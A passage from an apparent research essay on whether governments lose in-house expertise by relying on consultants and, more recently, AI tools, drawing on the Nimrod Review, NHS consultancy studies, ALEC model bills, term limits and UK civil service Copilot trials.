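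GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969), from the US government's audit office, estimated total research spending at $17.3 billion, with about the same share going outside government as seven years earlier. Changes in competence are harder to trace. Acquisition Talk mentions a 1966 study, Project Hindsight, that rated government laboratories as comparable to industry, which does not suggest a collapse. But it also describes how the Pentagon's new budgeting system under Robert McNamara, who had signed the Bell Report, took away the role of the Army's technical services and the Navy's bureaus and directed money towards large contractors.

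### The safety assessment that nobody checked

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British defence secretary commissioned an inquiry from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The review comes closer than any other official inquiry to showing a government body accepting bad expert work that it had the right to refuse.

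The work was a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an aircraft is safe to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2004, and the ministry's Nimrod project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a company the ministry had created in 2001 from most of its research laboratories, acted as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems then gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the job.

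The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task. The team signed off the company's reports without reading them carefully or otherwise checking them. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read any of the reports, and the project team was poorly placed to notice because it had read little itself. The team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed the fire risk as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that the team had "outsourced its thinking" and had failed at every stage to act as an intelligent customer.

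Noticing that 40% of the entries in a report are unfinished takes no knowledge of aircraft, so this case does not prove the third link, that people who have lost a skill cannot judge the work they receive. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so they treated the exercise as paperwork. Experts who did not read the reports would have missed the problem too. Engineering judgement mattered more later, when the team decided that the fire risk was tolerable, and a more skilled team might well have decided differently.

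The aircraft's history suggests that in-house expertise might not have saved it. Manufacturers introduced the dangerous features in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and the air force's own engineers flew and maintained the aircraft for decades without recognising the combined danger. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. Outsourcing did not create the original mistake, but it helped to waste the best chance to catch it, which was the safety case.

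Outsourcing was only one of several pressures. In the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes a defence logistics organisation that had to cut its costs by a fifth in about five years while supporting wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, ended full airworthiness audits and let its aircraft engineering skills weaken. It still had people who could see the danger in 1998, when an internal team warned of low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, but officials dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

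The same chapter does connect consultants to the weakened checks in one way. In December 1997 the ministry hired the consultancy McKinsey to review how it bought equipment, and McKinsey recommended reorganising the work around integrated project teams, one of which was the Nimrod team. Haddon-Cave does not blame McKinsey for the accident, and he credits the wider reforms with real achievements. McKinsey's advice contained no judgement about aircraft safety, but it affected how well the ministry could check later advice.

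Haddon-Cave's worries about outsourcing went beyond this aircraft. According to Taylor's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform*, he feared that it was eroding the armed forces' ability and confidence to think for themselves, weakening them as intelligent customers and draining skilled people into industry. He also thought that much of the work might cost less in-house. Bernard Gray, a former ministerial adviser who reviewed defence procurement in the same month, held that only the private sector had the talent for much of this work, and proposed that a company run the procurement organisation. If industry had been hiring the ministry's engineers for years, the drain Haddon-Cave feared could explain the lack of talent Gray saw in government.

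### Letters, hearings and spending totals

In a September 2020 letter to two senior officials, Lord Agnew, a minister in the British Cabinet Office and Treasury, wrote that reliance on consultants "infantilises the civil service by depriving our brightest people of opportunities" to work on difficult problems (Johnstone, 2020, *Civil service “infantilised” by use of consultants, Cabinet Office minister says*). He noted that departments had their own graduate recruits but paid consultancies for "similar people at a vastly inflated cost".

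If the people really were similar, departments were buying hours of work rather than rare expertise, and the consultancy's graduates were getting the experience that junior officials would otherwise have had. This is the worry about missed learning, and it concerns the second link. Agnew wrote his letter having seen the system from inside, but he was a minister trying to cut spending, and he did not compare officials who had worked on hard problems with those who had not.

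Civil Service World's *'Good people are trapped inside the system'* reported that Agnew also blamed "a desperate shortage" of commercial, procurement and contract-management skills on the decline of proper technical assessment before promotion. An intelligent customer needs those skills, and a civil service that promotes people without testing for them could be short of them even if it never hired a consultant.

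Dave Penman, the head of the senior civil servants' union, replied that departments had used consultants to meet ministers' demands. His argument has some merit. Global Government Forum's *UK considers in-house consultancy amidst No10 in-fighting* cites National Audit Office figures showing that payments to consultancies trebled from around £500 million to £1.5 billion between 2016 and 2018, as departments prepared to leave the European Union. No government keeps enough spare trade negotiators and customs planners for such an event. Agnew answered that four years after the referendum, the civil service should have developed the ability to do the work itself.

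In France, the upper house of parliament had far better access to evidence. Over four months, its committee of inquiry held 40 hearings, heard 47 people under oath and sent out 131 questionnaires, according to the Sénat (2022). It also collected some 7,300 documents. The committee's report, *Un phénomène tentaculaire* (Sénat, 2022), describes consultants' influence as a "tentacular phenomenon". It put the cost of outside consultants at €893 million in 2021, up from €379 million in 2018, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. These sums include computer work as well as policy advice, and 2021 was a pandemic year.

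The senators also examined what consultants were paid to do. According to Le Journal du Gers, the state had subcontracted work on the pandemic response, the reform of legal aid, speed cameras and the evaluation of the national health strategy, among other areas. McKinsey received €957,674 to prepare a pension reform that the government then abandoned. The Sénat's *Cabinets de conseil* (2022) also warns of firms that offer to work free of charge to build a reputation or make themselves indispensable. A consultant in the Finnish study described a similar approach with paid work, in which a modest first project leads to a series of new contracts.

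This is good evidence that consultants worked close to the centre of French policy, but weaker evidence about expertise. An abandoned reform wastes money whoever prepares it, and a spending total does not show whether officials were doing less analysis or simply had more to do. The inquiry had an obvious political setting, since the Communist group initiated it and it reported a few weeks before a presidential election, but its chairman came from the centre-right and the bill that followed had cross-party support. According to the Sénat, the National Assembly passed only one of the bill's nineteen articles unchanged. The Sénat's law committee nevertheless acknowledged that controls on the state's use of consultants had improved considerably since the inquiry.

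In its *Audit of Employment* (2023), Australia's Department of Finance estimated that the federal government used an external workforce equivalent to nearly 54,000 full-time staff in 2021–22, at a cost of A$20.8 billion. The permanent public service had about 144,000 employees, so there was more than one outside worker for every three officials. The external figure covers contractors and the employees of outsourced service providers as well as consultants, so most outside staff were not writing policy advice.

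The Australian case is the clearest example of a political choice. Earlier governments had capped the number of permanent staff without an equivalent cap on contractors. A department with more work than its cap allowed had to hire from outside, even if it knew how to do the job and a permanent employee would have been cheaper. The Labor government that published the audit had campaigned against this arrangement and later began to bring work back in-house. The audit supports the first link by showing that outsiders were doing a large amount of the government's work, but it did not test whether anyone had lost a skill.

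### Three ways to end up dependent

In all these countries a public body came to rely on outsiders. Its remaining staff may have lost skills through lack of practice, skilled people may have left, or politicians may have decided that outsiders should do the work regardless of what the staff could do. The four links describe only the first of these causes, which is the hardest to find in the cases. The Bell Report is mainly about scientists leaving for better pay, the Finnish consultant filled a gap left by a departed official, and Australia's cap was a political decision.

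These causes need different remedies. Higher salaries may bring back scientists who left, and lifting a staff cap may be enough where skilled staff are still in place or easy to hire. Neither would quickly help a department whose remaining analysts had forgotten how to do the work. One cause can also lead to another. A staff cap leads a department to buy analysis, its best analysts then leave because the interesting work has gone elsewhere, and after some years those who remain have little practice.

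Politicians or managers may even want the government to lose in-house expertise. Ylönen and Kuusela found that the people behind large reorganisations in Finland often wanted to break up existing structures, and liked constant change because it shattered old ways of working. A reformer who believes that officials use their knowledge to block change, as Weber said Prussian officials did, may intend some of that knowledge to be lost.

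### The argument that dependence feeds itself

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington connect these causes in *The Big Con* (2023). They argue that governments came to believe business could do most things better, so they cut their own staff and contracted the work out. The remaining staff got less practice and became less able to do the next task or manage the contractor who did it, which gave governments a reason to buy again. Meanwhile, the supplier earned fees that exceeded the value it created and bore little of the risk if the project failed.

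The supplier's motive is the main addition to the four links. A consultancy makes money from repeat business, so it has little reason to leave a client able to manage without it. In *The Consulting Trap*, Chris Hurl and Leah Werner put more weight on the supplier's side, describing how large professional service firms embed themselves in government and profit from the weakness that earlier cuts and contracts produced. They attribute governments' dependence to this business strategy as well as to governments' own neglect.

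Consultancies usually reply that they supply scarce skills and extra capacity for short periods, and that a government would waste money by keeping these permanently. Ministers have made similar arguments. In a written answer in December 2020, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2020), Lord True defended the use of private firms in the pandemic as a way to buy quickly and obtain specialist solutions. The argument is strongest for tasks that a government faces only once, such as planning the departure from the European Union.

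The two sides make different predictions. If a department buys extra capacity for an emergency, its spending should fall when the emergency ends. If it has become dependent, it should keep buying and need help with tasks it once handled alone. The finance ministry was paying the Finnish pay consultancy much more after seven years than at the start, which looks more like dependence than an emergency. The figures for British spending between 2016 and 2018 and French spending between 2018 and 2021 are consistent with both explanations, because they cover only the periods when the extra work was arriving.

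Even steady spending on outside firms would not prove that a public body had lost expertise. A city with too few bridges to keep an inspector busy may sensibly hire a firm every year, as long as it can still tell a good inspection from a bad one. Mazzucato and Collington's examples, like Hurl and Werner's, show convincingly why firms might prefer clients who can't judge their work. But neither book follows similar public bodies that bought different amounts of advice to see whose skills declined.

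### Why inquiries find what they find

Official inquiries usually follow a disaster, a scandal or a jump in spending. If two aircraft have equally poor safety cases and only one crashes, only that one is likely to get a long inquiry. This makes it hard to tell from inquiries whether outsourcing causes failures or is merely common.

Suppose that 80 of 100 departments outsource heavily, and that one department in twenty suffers a serious failure whether it outsources or not. On average, four of the five resulting inquiries would find heavy outsourcing, and each could plausibly blame it. If outsourcing instead doubled the risk, the share of failed departments that outsourced heavily would rise from 80% to only 89%, a difference too small to detect from a small number of inquiries.

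Haddon-Cave found twelve parallels between the causes of the Nimrod accident and those of the loss of the American space shuttle Columbia, including staff cuts and the dangers of outsourcing to contractors. But both cases were failures, and it would have been more informative to compare Nimrod with aircraft fleets that went through similar cuts and outsourcing without an accident, and with fleets that kept all their engineers and had accidents anyway.

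Inquiries are much better at tracing a mechanism. Haddon-Cave could establish who had read which report, and the Finnish researchers could match a consultant's account of his influence with the director's. Spending totals would have shown neither. But the cases contain almost no measurements of what staff could do before outsiders arrived, and few comparisons with similar bodies that kept their expertise. Panel studies, which follow many organisations over several years, can supply some of those comparisons, and researchers have done such studies of hospital trusts in England's National Health Service.

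## Statistical studies of public bodies that buy or lack expertise

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs its hospitals through trusts, public bodies that each manage one or more hospitals and employ their own managers. A trust usually decides whether to hire management consultants and reports the cost in its annual accounts, so researchers can compare more than a hundred similar organisations that bought very different amounts of advice. A group led by Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and Gianluca Veronesi has used these accounts to study whether the advice made hospitals more efficient and whether it displaced their managers.

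### Fees, costs and repeat business

Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, studied almost every acute hospital trust in England from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The average trust paid consultants £1.2 million a year. The researchers measured efficiency mainly with the NHS Reference Cost Index, which compares what a trust spends on its mix of treatments with the national average for the same mix. A score of 110 means unit costs are 10% above average. They allowed for each trust's size, hospital type, local prices and previous year's efficiency.

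Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. Each extra £100,000 in fees went with a rise of about 0.1 points in the index and, on a second measure, about £880 in extra costs. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because the average trust spent around £325 million in 2012/13, which makes a tenth of a point worth roughly £325,000. If the £880 figure is right, the advice was a poor investment but did little further harm, whereas the index figure implies that it cost the trust more than three times its fee. The study is therefore better evidence that consultancy failed to save money than of how much it wasted.

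Inefficiency might lead hospitals to hire consultants, since a hospital in trouble has more reason to seek help. The researchers found that poor efficiency did not predict spending on consultants, while spending did predict poor efficiency a year later. This counts against the simplest version of that explanation, but a board might still foresee an expensive building project and hire consultants before the costs appear. Haigh (2018), writing for a firm that analyses the consulting industry, also objected that the accounts may record temporary workers as consultants. The accounting rules restrict the category to advice and assistance, but trusts may not all have applied them in the same way. However, the University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* reports that a third of the trusts in the highest-spending quarter became moderately more efficient.

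A hospital can waste money on advice without losing any skill, so these results provide little evidence about erosion. The group's next study, *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2021), is more relevant. It found that past use of consultants was associated with greater use later, although efficiency had not improved. PolicyBristol's summary of the study, *A consultancy habit?*, puts the loss of efficiency at between 3.5% and 8%, depending on the measure. The heaviest users were not the worst performers, and they had relatively more managers than other trusts.

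This pattern looks more like dependence than emergency buying, but a lasting need for advice would also produce it. For example, a trust that pays for its buildings through a thirty-year private finance contract may need financial advisers every year. Last year's spending would then predict this year's, even if the advisers had no effect on the staff's own expertise. A better test would follow trusts that had to buy advice once, for some outside reason, to see whether they kept buying it.

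Buying more advice after it has failed to cut costs does not prove poor judgement, because organisations also hire consultants to make decisions look legitimate, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues note. A trust manager who wanted outside backing for closing a ward, for example, may have got it even though the advice saved no money.

The rules have also changed since the years these studies cover. Consultancy.uk's *Higher consulting spending makes NHS trusts less efficient, study suggests* reports that since 2015 the trusts in the worst financial trouble have needed a regulator's approval for any consultancy contract above £50,000. The researchers now describe the results more cautiously. The University of Bristol's *Use of external management consultancy in the NHS*, a page about their later work, refers to outcomes that are "sometimes (but not always)" inefficient.

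### Whether consultants displaced managers

*Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) provides the main statistical evidence against the first link, the claim that a government does less of its own analysis when it buys analysis from others. The study covered about 125 hospital trusts a year from 2008/09 to 2013/14, for a total of 641 observations, each covering one trust in one year. Average spending on consultants nearly tripled over the period. Managers made up 2.2% of the average trust's staff. If consultants were replacing managers, that share should have fallen where spending rose.

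A simple correlation cannot show how managers affect consultancy spending, because managers also hire the consultants. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables to look only at differences in the number of managers caused by something that does not otherwise affect consultancy spending. They also estimated two equations together, one for spending and one for the share of managers. They separately analysed the roughly 16% of managers whose work resembles consulting, meaning those who plan, analyse and redesign what other staff do.

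| Relationship | Single-equation estimate (standard error) | Joint estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of consultancy spending on managers' share of staff | not estimated | −0.009 (0.015) |
| Effect of managers' share of staff on consultancy spending | 34.4 (19.9) | 170.0 (29.5) |
| Effect of internal-consulting managers' share of all managers on consultancy spending | −4.2 (1.6) | −18.5 (3.1) |

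The estimate of −0.009 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues conclude that the use of consultants "does not lead to a 'hollowing out' of in-house management functions". The estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. Because the equation uses the logarithm of spending, −0.009 means that when a trust doubles its spending, managers' share of staff falls by about 0.6 percentage points. The average share is only 2.2%, so that would be a loss of more than a quarter of the managers. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a doubling runs from a fall of 2.7 points, more than the average trust's entire share, to a rise of 1.4 points. The data are therefore compatible with severe hollowing out, no hollowing out, or a large expansion of management.

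Another weakness is that the equation compares spending and managers in the same year, although the hypothesis was about a later decline. A trust that stopped replacing managers as they retired would lose them over many years, and little of that loss would appear in the year it hired the consultants.

The finding that trusts with more managers buy more advice is also fragile. In the single-equation model, it is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. A 10% increase in managers goes with about 8% more spending in that model and about 45% more in the joint one, although the paper itself gives 3.4%. In the raw data, trusts with proportionately more managers spent less on advice. This may be because large trusts have proportionately fewer managers and buy more advice.

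One of the instruments is also doubtful. To estimate how managers affect consultancy spending, the researchers used the previous year's spending as an instrument, which is valid only if it affects this year's spending solely through the number of managers. But the same group had already argued that using consultants creates further demand for them. If so, last year's spending also affects this year's directly. The researchers report that their instruments passed a standard test, but it mainly checks whether the instruments agree with one another, so it can miss a flaw they share.

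The result for internal-consulting managers is more consistent. Each additional percentage point in their share was associated with about 4% less spending on outside advice in the single-equation model, and the joint model also shows a reduction. These staff may have done work that would otherwise have gone to consultants. They may also have kept rivals out to protect their jobs, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest. In either case, a trust that lost such staff would probably buy more outside advice, which could start a cycle of dependence. The group has since studied how trusts might combine internal teams with outside firms in *Blending internal and external consultancy in the NHS* (2025).

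Even a precise estimate of zero would not settle the main question, because the study counts managers but does not measure what they can do. Suppose a trust keeps all twenty of its planning managers but moves them from analysing admissions to supervising consultants who do the analysis. The trust would become what Boston feared, an organisation of contract managers, but the English data could not distinguish it from a trust whose managers still did the analysis themselves.

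Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and Veronesi (2018), in *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS*, had publicly asked the health secretary for a moratorium on hiring consultants, so they were not defending the consulting industry. They also warn that hospital managers may be unusual. Doctors hold much of the power in a hospital, so managers may welcome consultants as allies, whereas ministry officials would see them as competitors.

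### What a competent buyer gains

The third link is that staff who have lost a skill can no longer judge the work they receive. Researchers rarely observe officials judging work, but they can observe whether purchases go better when the buyer is more competent. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) matches the performance of individual US federal contracts for services and construction works with data on the competence of the bureau that awarded them.

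A bureau with troubled contracts may lose its best people, so low competence could be a result of bad procurement as well as a cause. To separate the two, Decarolis and colleagues used the deaths of certain types of employee. A death is unlikely to be related to how the bureau's contracts are going, so if delays increase afterwards, the loss of that person's ability is a plausible cause. They found that greater competence substantially reduced delays, cost overruns and the number of times the parties renegotiated a contract.

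This is some of the best causal evidence that a buyer's own expertise matters. However, a death also leaves colleagues grieving, work piling up and a post empty, all of which could delay contracts even if the person who died had been no better at the job than anyone else.

Cooperation within the office seems to explain much of the effect. An earlier version of the research, *Buyer Quality and Procurement Outcomes* (Iossa, Decarolis and colleagues, 2016), measured the quality of buyers with a survey of federal employees and found that perceived cooperation predicted good procurement better than any other trait it examined. Competence may therefore belong partly to the team, so a department could keep several excellent economists and still buy badly if they never spoke to the people who wrote the contracts.

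Delays and overruns are also easier to see than errors in advice. A report on hospital payments can arrive on time and within budget and still overlook the missing nurses. The American study supports the intelligent customer idea for purchases in general, but it does not show how much economics an official must know to reject a flawed economic analysis.

Frigo and Mocetti (2025), in *The effects of digitalization on the functioning of the public sector*, found that Italian authorities awarded contracts faster after moving to electronic procurement. The benefits were greatest for competitive tenders and in local authorities that had been less transparent or had better-qualified staff. The finding on staff counts against the hope that software will make up for missing expertise. But it may not carry over to AI advice, because an electronic tendering system handles a procedure and does not recommend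 a policy.

### Lawmakers who borrow their bills

The fourth link is the claim that a government unable to judge advice cannot refuse it, and that the adviser comes to hold effective authority. Researchers can test part of this claim in American state legislatures, whose resources differ widely. California pays its legislators more than $100,000 a year and gives each of them about nine staff, while New Hampshire pays $100 and meets for 45 days. Lobby groups offer ready-made bills to legislators in both kinds of state, and researchers can check which ones become law.

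Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, studied the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills. ALEC also supplies research, talking points and expert witnesses. It makes no campaign contributions, which helps separate the influence of its advice from that of money, although companies pay for many legislators to attend its meetings.

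Hertel-Fernandez obtained an internal ALEC document listing 231 enactments of its model bills in 1995 and combined it with a legislator survey from the same year. The median state enacted three. His statistical model predicts 14 enactments in states where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy and about two in states where they spent the largest. States with better-paid, better-staffed legislatures and longer sessions also enacted fewer, after allowing for how conservative the state's government was.

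The same pattern appeared among 1,236 legislators in ten states. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know more about their subject. ALEC's model bills accounted for a predicted 7% of the bills sponsored by legislators with three or more leadership posts, and 17% of the bills sponsored by legislators with none. Differences between states cannot explain the gap, because the analysis compared legislators with colleagues in the same state. But leaders are also more senior and may have had their own legislative plans for years.

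Legislators who use a lobby's bill may agree with it. Hertel-Fernandez draws on a theory that lobbying mostly helps allies do what they already want, and conservatives sponsored far more of ALEC's bills than liberals did. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser and the decider share many aims, so a busy conservative who relies on ALEC's bill may be well served and has not obviously lost control.

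However, some legislators seem to have sponsored bills they would have opposed if they had understood them. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate who co-chaired his legislature's progressive caucus, said some of its members had introduced ALEC bills because they believed the bills were merely good for business. Hope blamed a lack of staff, saying "we don't know what we don't know". His account is only one legislator's testimony, but it matches the fourth link almost exactly.

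Hertel-Fernandez also argues that scarce resources matter most when legislators are conservative. Moving from the best- to the worst-resourced legislature adds eleven predicted enactments in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. But his model estimates proportional changes, so the same percentage increase adds more enactments in states that already enact many bills. The direct statistical test of whether ideology strengthens the effect was not significant, either among states or among individual legislators.

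The study covers a single year and compares legislatures that had always differed. Lobbyists did not weaken New Hampshire's legislature by writing its bills. The results therefore concern a shortage of expertise and time, whatever the reason for it, and cannot show that relying on outsiders causes it.

Wen (2024), in *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy*, tracked a model ride-hailing law across all fifty states from 2015 to 2019. Uber and Lyft had drafted the law through ALEC in December 2014, and it covered matters such as insurance and driver background checks. Wen used software to compare its text with the 86 laws that states passed. The laws resembled the model more closely where the companies hired more lobbyists, but this effect was weaker in legislatures with more staff, higher pay and longer sessions.

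Public hearings weakened the effect of lobbying even more. A large increase in the number of lobbyists raised the similarity score by 294% where the legislature held no hearing, and by 9% where it held one. These percentages deserve little weight. The laws already scored 0.68 on average on a scale that ends at 1, so a rise of anything like 294% from there was impossible. Legislatures that held hearings may also have been more sceptical to begin with. The direction is still informative, because a hearing lets taxi firms, drivers and academics point out what the companies left out, even when legislators have no expertise of their own. Press coverage had a similar effect. Both results fit Weber's observation that rulers can protect themselves with rival experts and public criticism, and they suggest that decision-makers who cannot judge advice on their own may still be able to refuse it.

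An adviser can shape legislation without making the state richer or poorer. Biolsi and Leguizamón (2025), in *Corporate influence, conservative “model bills,” and state economic outcomes*, found that enacting many ALEC bills had no effect on a state's economic output, once they accounted for how free its economy already was. But total output does not measure who gained and who lost, and a bill that moved money from employees to employers might leave it unchanged.

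### When experienced members have to leave

Term limits cause a loss of experience at a known date, which the studies of model bills lack. Twenty-one states adopted limits on legislators in the early 1990s, mostly through ballot initiatives, and the limits began to force members out in 1996. Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all fifty states in 2002 for *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* and found that the limits had almost no effect on the types of people who won office. This helps to isolate the effect of experience, because the new members resembled the old ones except that they had spent less time in the job.

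Under term limits, governors and the state bureaucracy gained influence, while party leaders and committee chairs lost it. An earlier book by Carey, Niemi and Powell, based on a previous survey, had suggested that power might also be moving to the legislature's own staff. Thad Kousser's 2005 book *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* looked at budgets as well as opinions, and found that legislatures under term limits made smaller changes to governors' proposals.

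These findings support the claim that decision-makers lose influence to people who know more than they do. But those who gained influence were largely elected governors and permanent officials, who are part of the government. If the concern is expertise within the state, term limits moved control from one part of the state to another. The result is closer to Weber's account of ministers and their officials than to the fear of consultocracy.

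The surveys measured influence by asking legislators, who may have blamed term limits for changes that had other causes. Organisations that work for legislatures have their own interest in the question. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (2006) describes a joint study by three of them, including the National Conference of State Legislatures, which concluded that term limits had made statehouses less powerful, less civil and less diverse. The claim about diversity is hard to reconcile with the finding by Carey and colleagues that the limits barely changed who won office.

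The US Congress gave up in-house expertise in 1995, when it stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment. Congress had created the office in 1972 to analyse technical questions for its committees, and the office's scientists and other specialists had produced about 750 reports, on subjects from missile defence to medical technology. Opponents considered the office slow and thought Congress could get the same advice from universities and other agencies.

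The effect of the closure is very hard to measure because there is no comparable legislature that kept its office. The House of Representatives also cut its committee staff by about a third in the same year, which could explain any later decline in the quality of technical legislation. Wen notes that congressional staff have declined while the number of bills has held steady and the issues have become more complex, which would increase reliance on lobbyists whether or not the office existed. In 2019 Congress's audit office, GAO, expanded its technology assessment team. This suggests that some members missed the advice, but it doesn't show which laws would have been different.

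Researchers could run a partial test by measuring how closely the text of bills on technical subjects followed lobbyists' drafts before and after 1995, and doing the same for bills on subjects the office never covered. If borrowing rose only for the technical bills, the closure would be a more plausible cause than the general cut in staff.

### The measurements that are missing

The fourth link has the most quantitative support, at least for legislators who lack staff, time or experience. Procurement research provides good but indirect evidence for the third link. The hospital studies leave the first unsettled because their estimates are too imprecise to show whether consultants displaced managers. None of this research supports the second link, that staff who do less analysis lose the skill, because no study tested what staff could do at two points in time.

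The gap matters most for the claim that dependence reinforces itself. Existing studies show that organisations with less expertise rely more on outsiders, or get less from them, but the claim also requires that reliance reduces expertise. If it does not, a government could buy more advice without becoming weaker, and could stop buying whenever it chose.

To test the second link, a researcher would need to know how much analysis each team did itself, which staff timesheets could show better than headcounts or fees. The researcher would also need to test each team's skill before it began to buy advice and again several years later, by asking staff to find planted errors and do analysis unaided. New recruits would need separate tests to identify skills they had never learned.

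Departments are easiest to compare when they adopt outside advice at different times for reasons unrelated to their skill, such as the order in which a central office renews contracts or installs an AI system. Those still waiting can then serve as a control group. In the earlier hypothetical example, the share of errors that officials caught fell from 80% to 54% after five years. An evaluator would need about 50 flawed papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, or more if officials in the same department tend to miss the same errors. The evaluator has to test staff before the advice arrives, because their earlier skill can't be measured afterwards.

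## Records and surveys of how governments use AI for policy work

A test of that kind would take years, but existing records can show whether officials have begun to hand analysis to AI, which is the first step in the argument.

Of the tasks officials give to AI, only synthesising evidence and recommending policies bear directly on the worry about lost expertise. In the hospital example, an official might have a language model summarise forty studies of how other countries pay hospitals, or ask it which payment formula to adopt. An official who stops reading studies or comparing options may eventually find it harder to judge a formula. Clerical help, such as having the model write the minutes of a meeting about the formula, doesn't take away that ability.

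### What British officials used the tools for

Redbox, the UK government's own AI tool, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, or about five per user. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, reports in its study *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* that the government was winding Redbox down by October. By then, many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 officials to use ChatGPT. A department could therefore stop using Redbox while using more AI overall.

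Redbox belonged to a package of tools nicknamed Humphrey, along with Consult and Parlex. Consult sorts replies to public consultations into themes. Parlex searches parliamentary debates so that officials can anticipate how members will react to a proposal. The effect of these two tools on in-house expertise depends on who did the reading before. If a department used to pay a contractor to sort 20,000 replies, its own staff lose no practice when it uses Consult instead. Parlex may affect in-house expertise more, because knowing how to get a measure through Parliament is the kind of expertise that Edward Page found officials already had.

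The largest British trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs. From October to December 2024, 20,000 government employees had licences. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it.

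The 26 minutes is an average of people's own estimates. In a survey near the end of the trial, 7,115 users chose from ranges of time saved, from less than five minutes a day to more than an hour. People who liked the tool were probably more likely to answer, and few can say how long an email would have taken them without it. In a later survey of the whole civil service, a quarter of those who answered said that AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton, 2026, *People Survey 2025*), whereas the trial's average comes to more than two hours. But everyone in the trial had a licence, and most of those who answered its survey used Copilot several times a week.

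The Department for Business and Trade took part in the trial with 1,000 licences and evaluated its own share in more detail. For the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), 300 licence holders kept a diary for a week and recorded 1,424 uses in sixteen categories. Grouped by how close they come to policy analysis, the categories look roughly like this:

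| Kind of use | Categories in the diaries | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical and editorial | meetings, emails, editing, proofreading, slides, images, scheduling | 60% |
| Closest to policy analysis | drafting reports or briefings, brainstorming, analysing data, summarising research | 20% |
| Could be either | simple questions, searches, computer code, other | 20% |

Summarising research, the task most like reading the forty hospital studies, made up only 3% of uses. No category covered asking what the government should do. An official who asked that might have recorded it as brainstorming or drafting a briefing, so the diaries can't show how often it happened.

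They do contain some evidence against the first link. The department asked whether people had done each task only because they had Copilot, and counted such tasks as extra work instead of time saved. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 1.7 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 1.6 to 0.5. A fair amount of this work was therefore analysis that nobody would otherwise have done, and officials lose no practice by giving such work to a model.

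The department was less enthusiastic about the tool than the Government Digital Service. It found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive, though it had collected little data on this. It also watched a few people do short tasks, in six sessions with Copilot and five without. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and took about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. In Excel they were slower and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 2.7 for the others. With so few people, one weak analyst could account for the Excel result, which also comes from a late 2024 version of the software.

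Both evaluations found Copilot less useful for policy work. The Government Digital Service reported that policy teams struggled with nuance and with sources with contrasting opinions. Policy and legal staff at the Department for Business and Trade used it for simple tasks but did not find it particularly useful for their roles. So the officials whose skills matter most to the argument were probably still doing most of their own analysis in 2024.

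In the diaries, about 22% of respondents also said they had seen Copilot present false or misleading information as fact, and 43% said they had not. The 43% figure is weak evidence of Copilot's accuracy, because people who lack the knowledge to spot an error would also say they had not seen one.

By April 2026 the Department for Business and Trade was routinely using AI for drafting and research. A member of parliament had asked whether it had used AI in the past year to help draft legislation or policy. In a minister's written reply, *Department for Business and Trade*, Dearden (2026) said that staff used Copilot and an in-house tool, DBT Assist, for work such as "initial drafts, summaries, or research". The reply did not separate legislation from policy, so an initial draft could be anything from a letter to a clause in a bill. Dearden added that a human must review or approve everything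 the tools produce. If the erosion argument is right, this safeguard would weaken over time. The reply did not indicate how often reviewers reject a draft.

### Surveys of managers

Otto and Donaghy (2026), in *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a British trade union for managers and professionals in public service, in August and September 2025. Of these, 63% had used AI themselves, and another 26% knew of others who had. Among those who had encountered AI at work, 75% mentioned its use for processing documents and information, 65% for meetings, 55% for writing, and 25% for technical and analytical work. Nine-tenths cited only basic, personal use.

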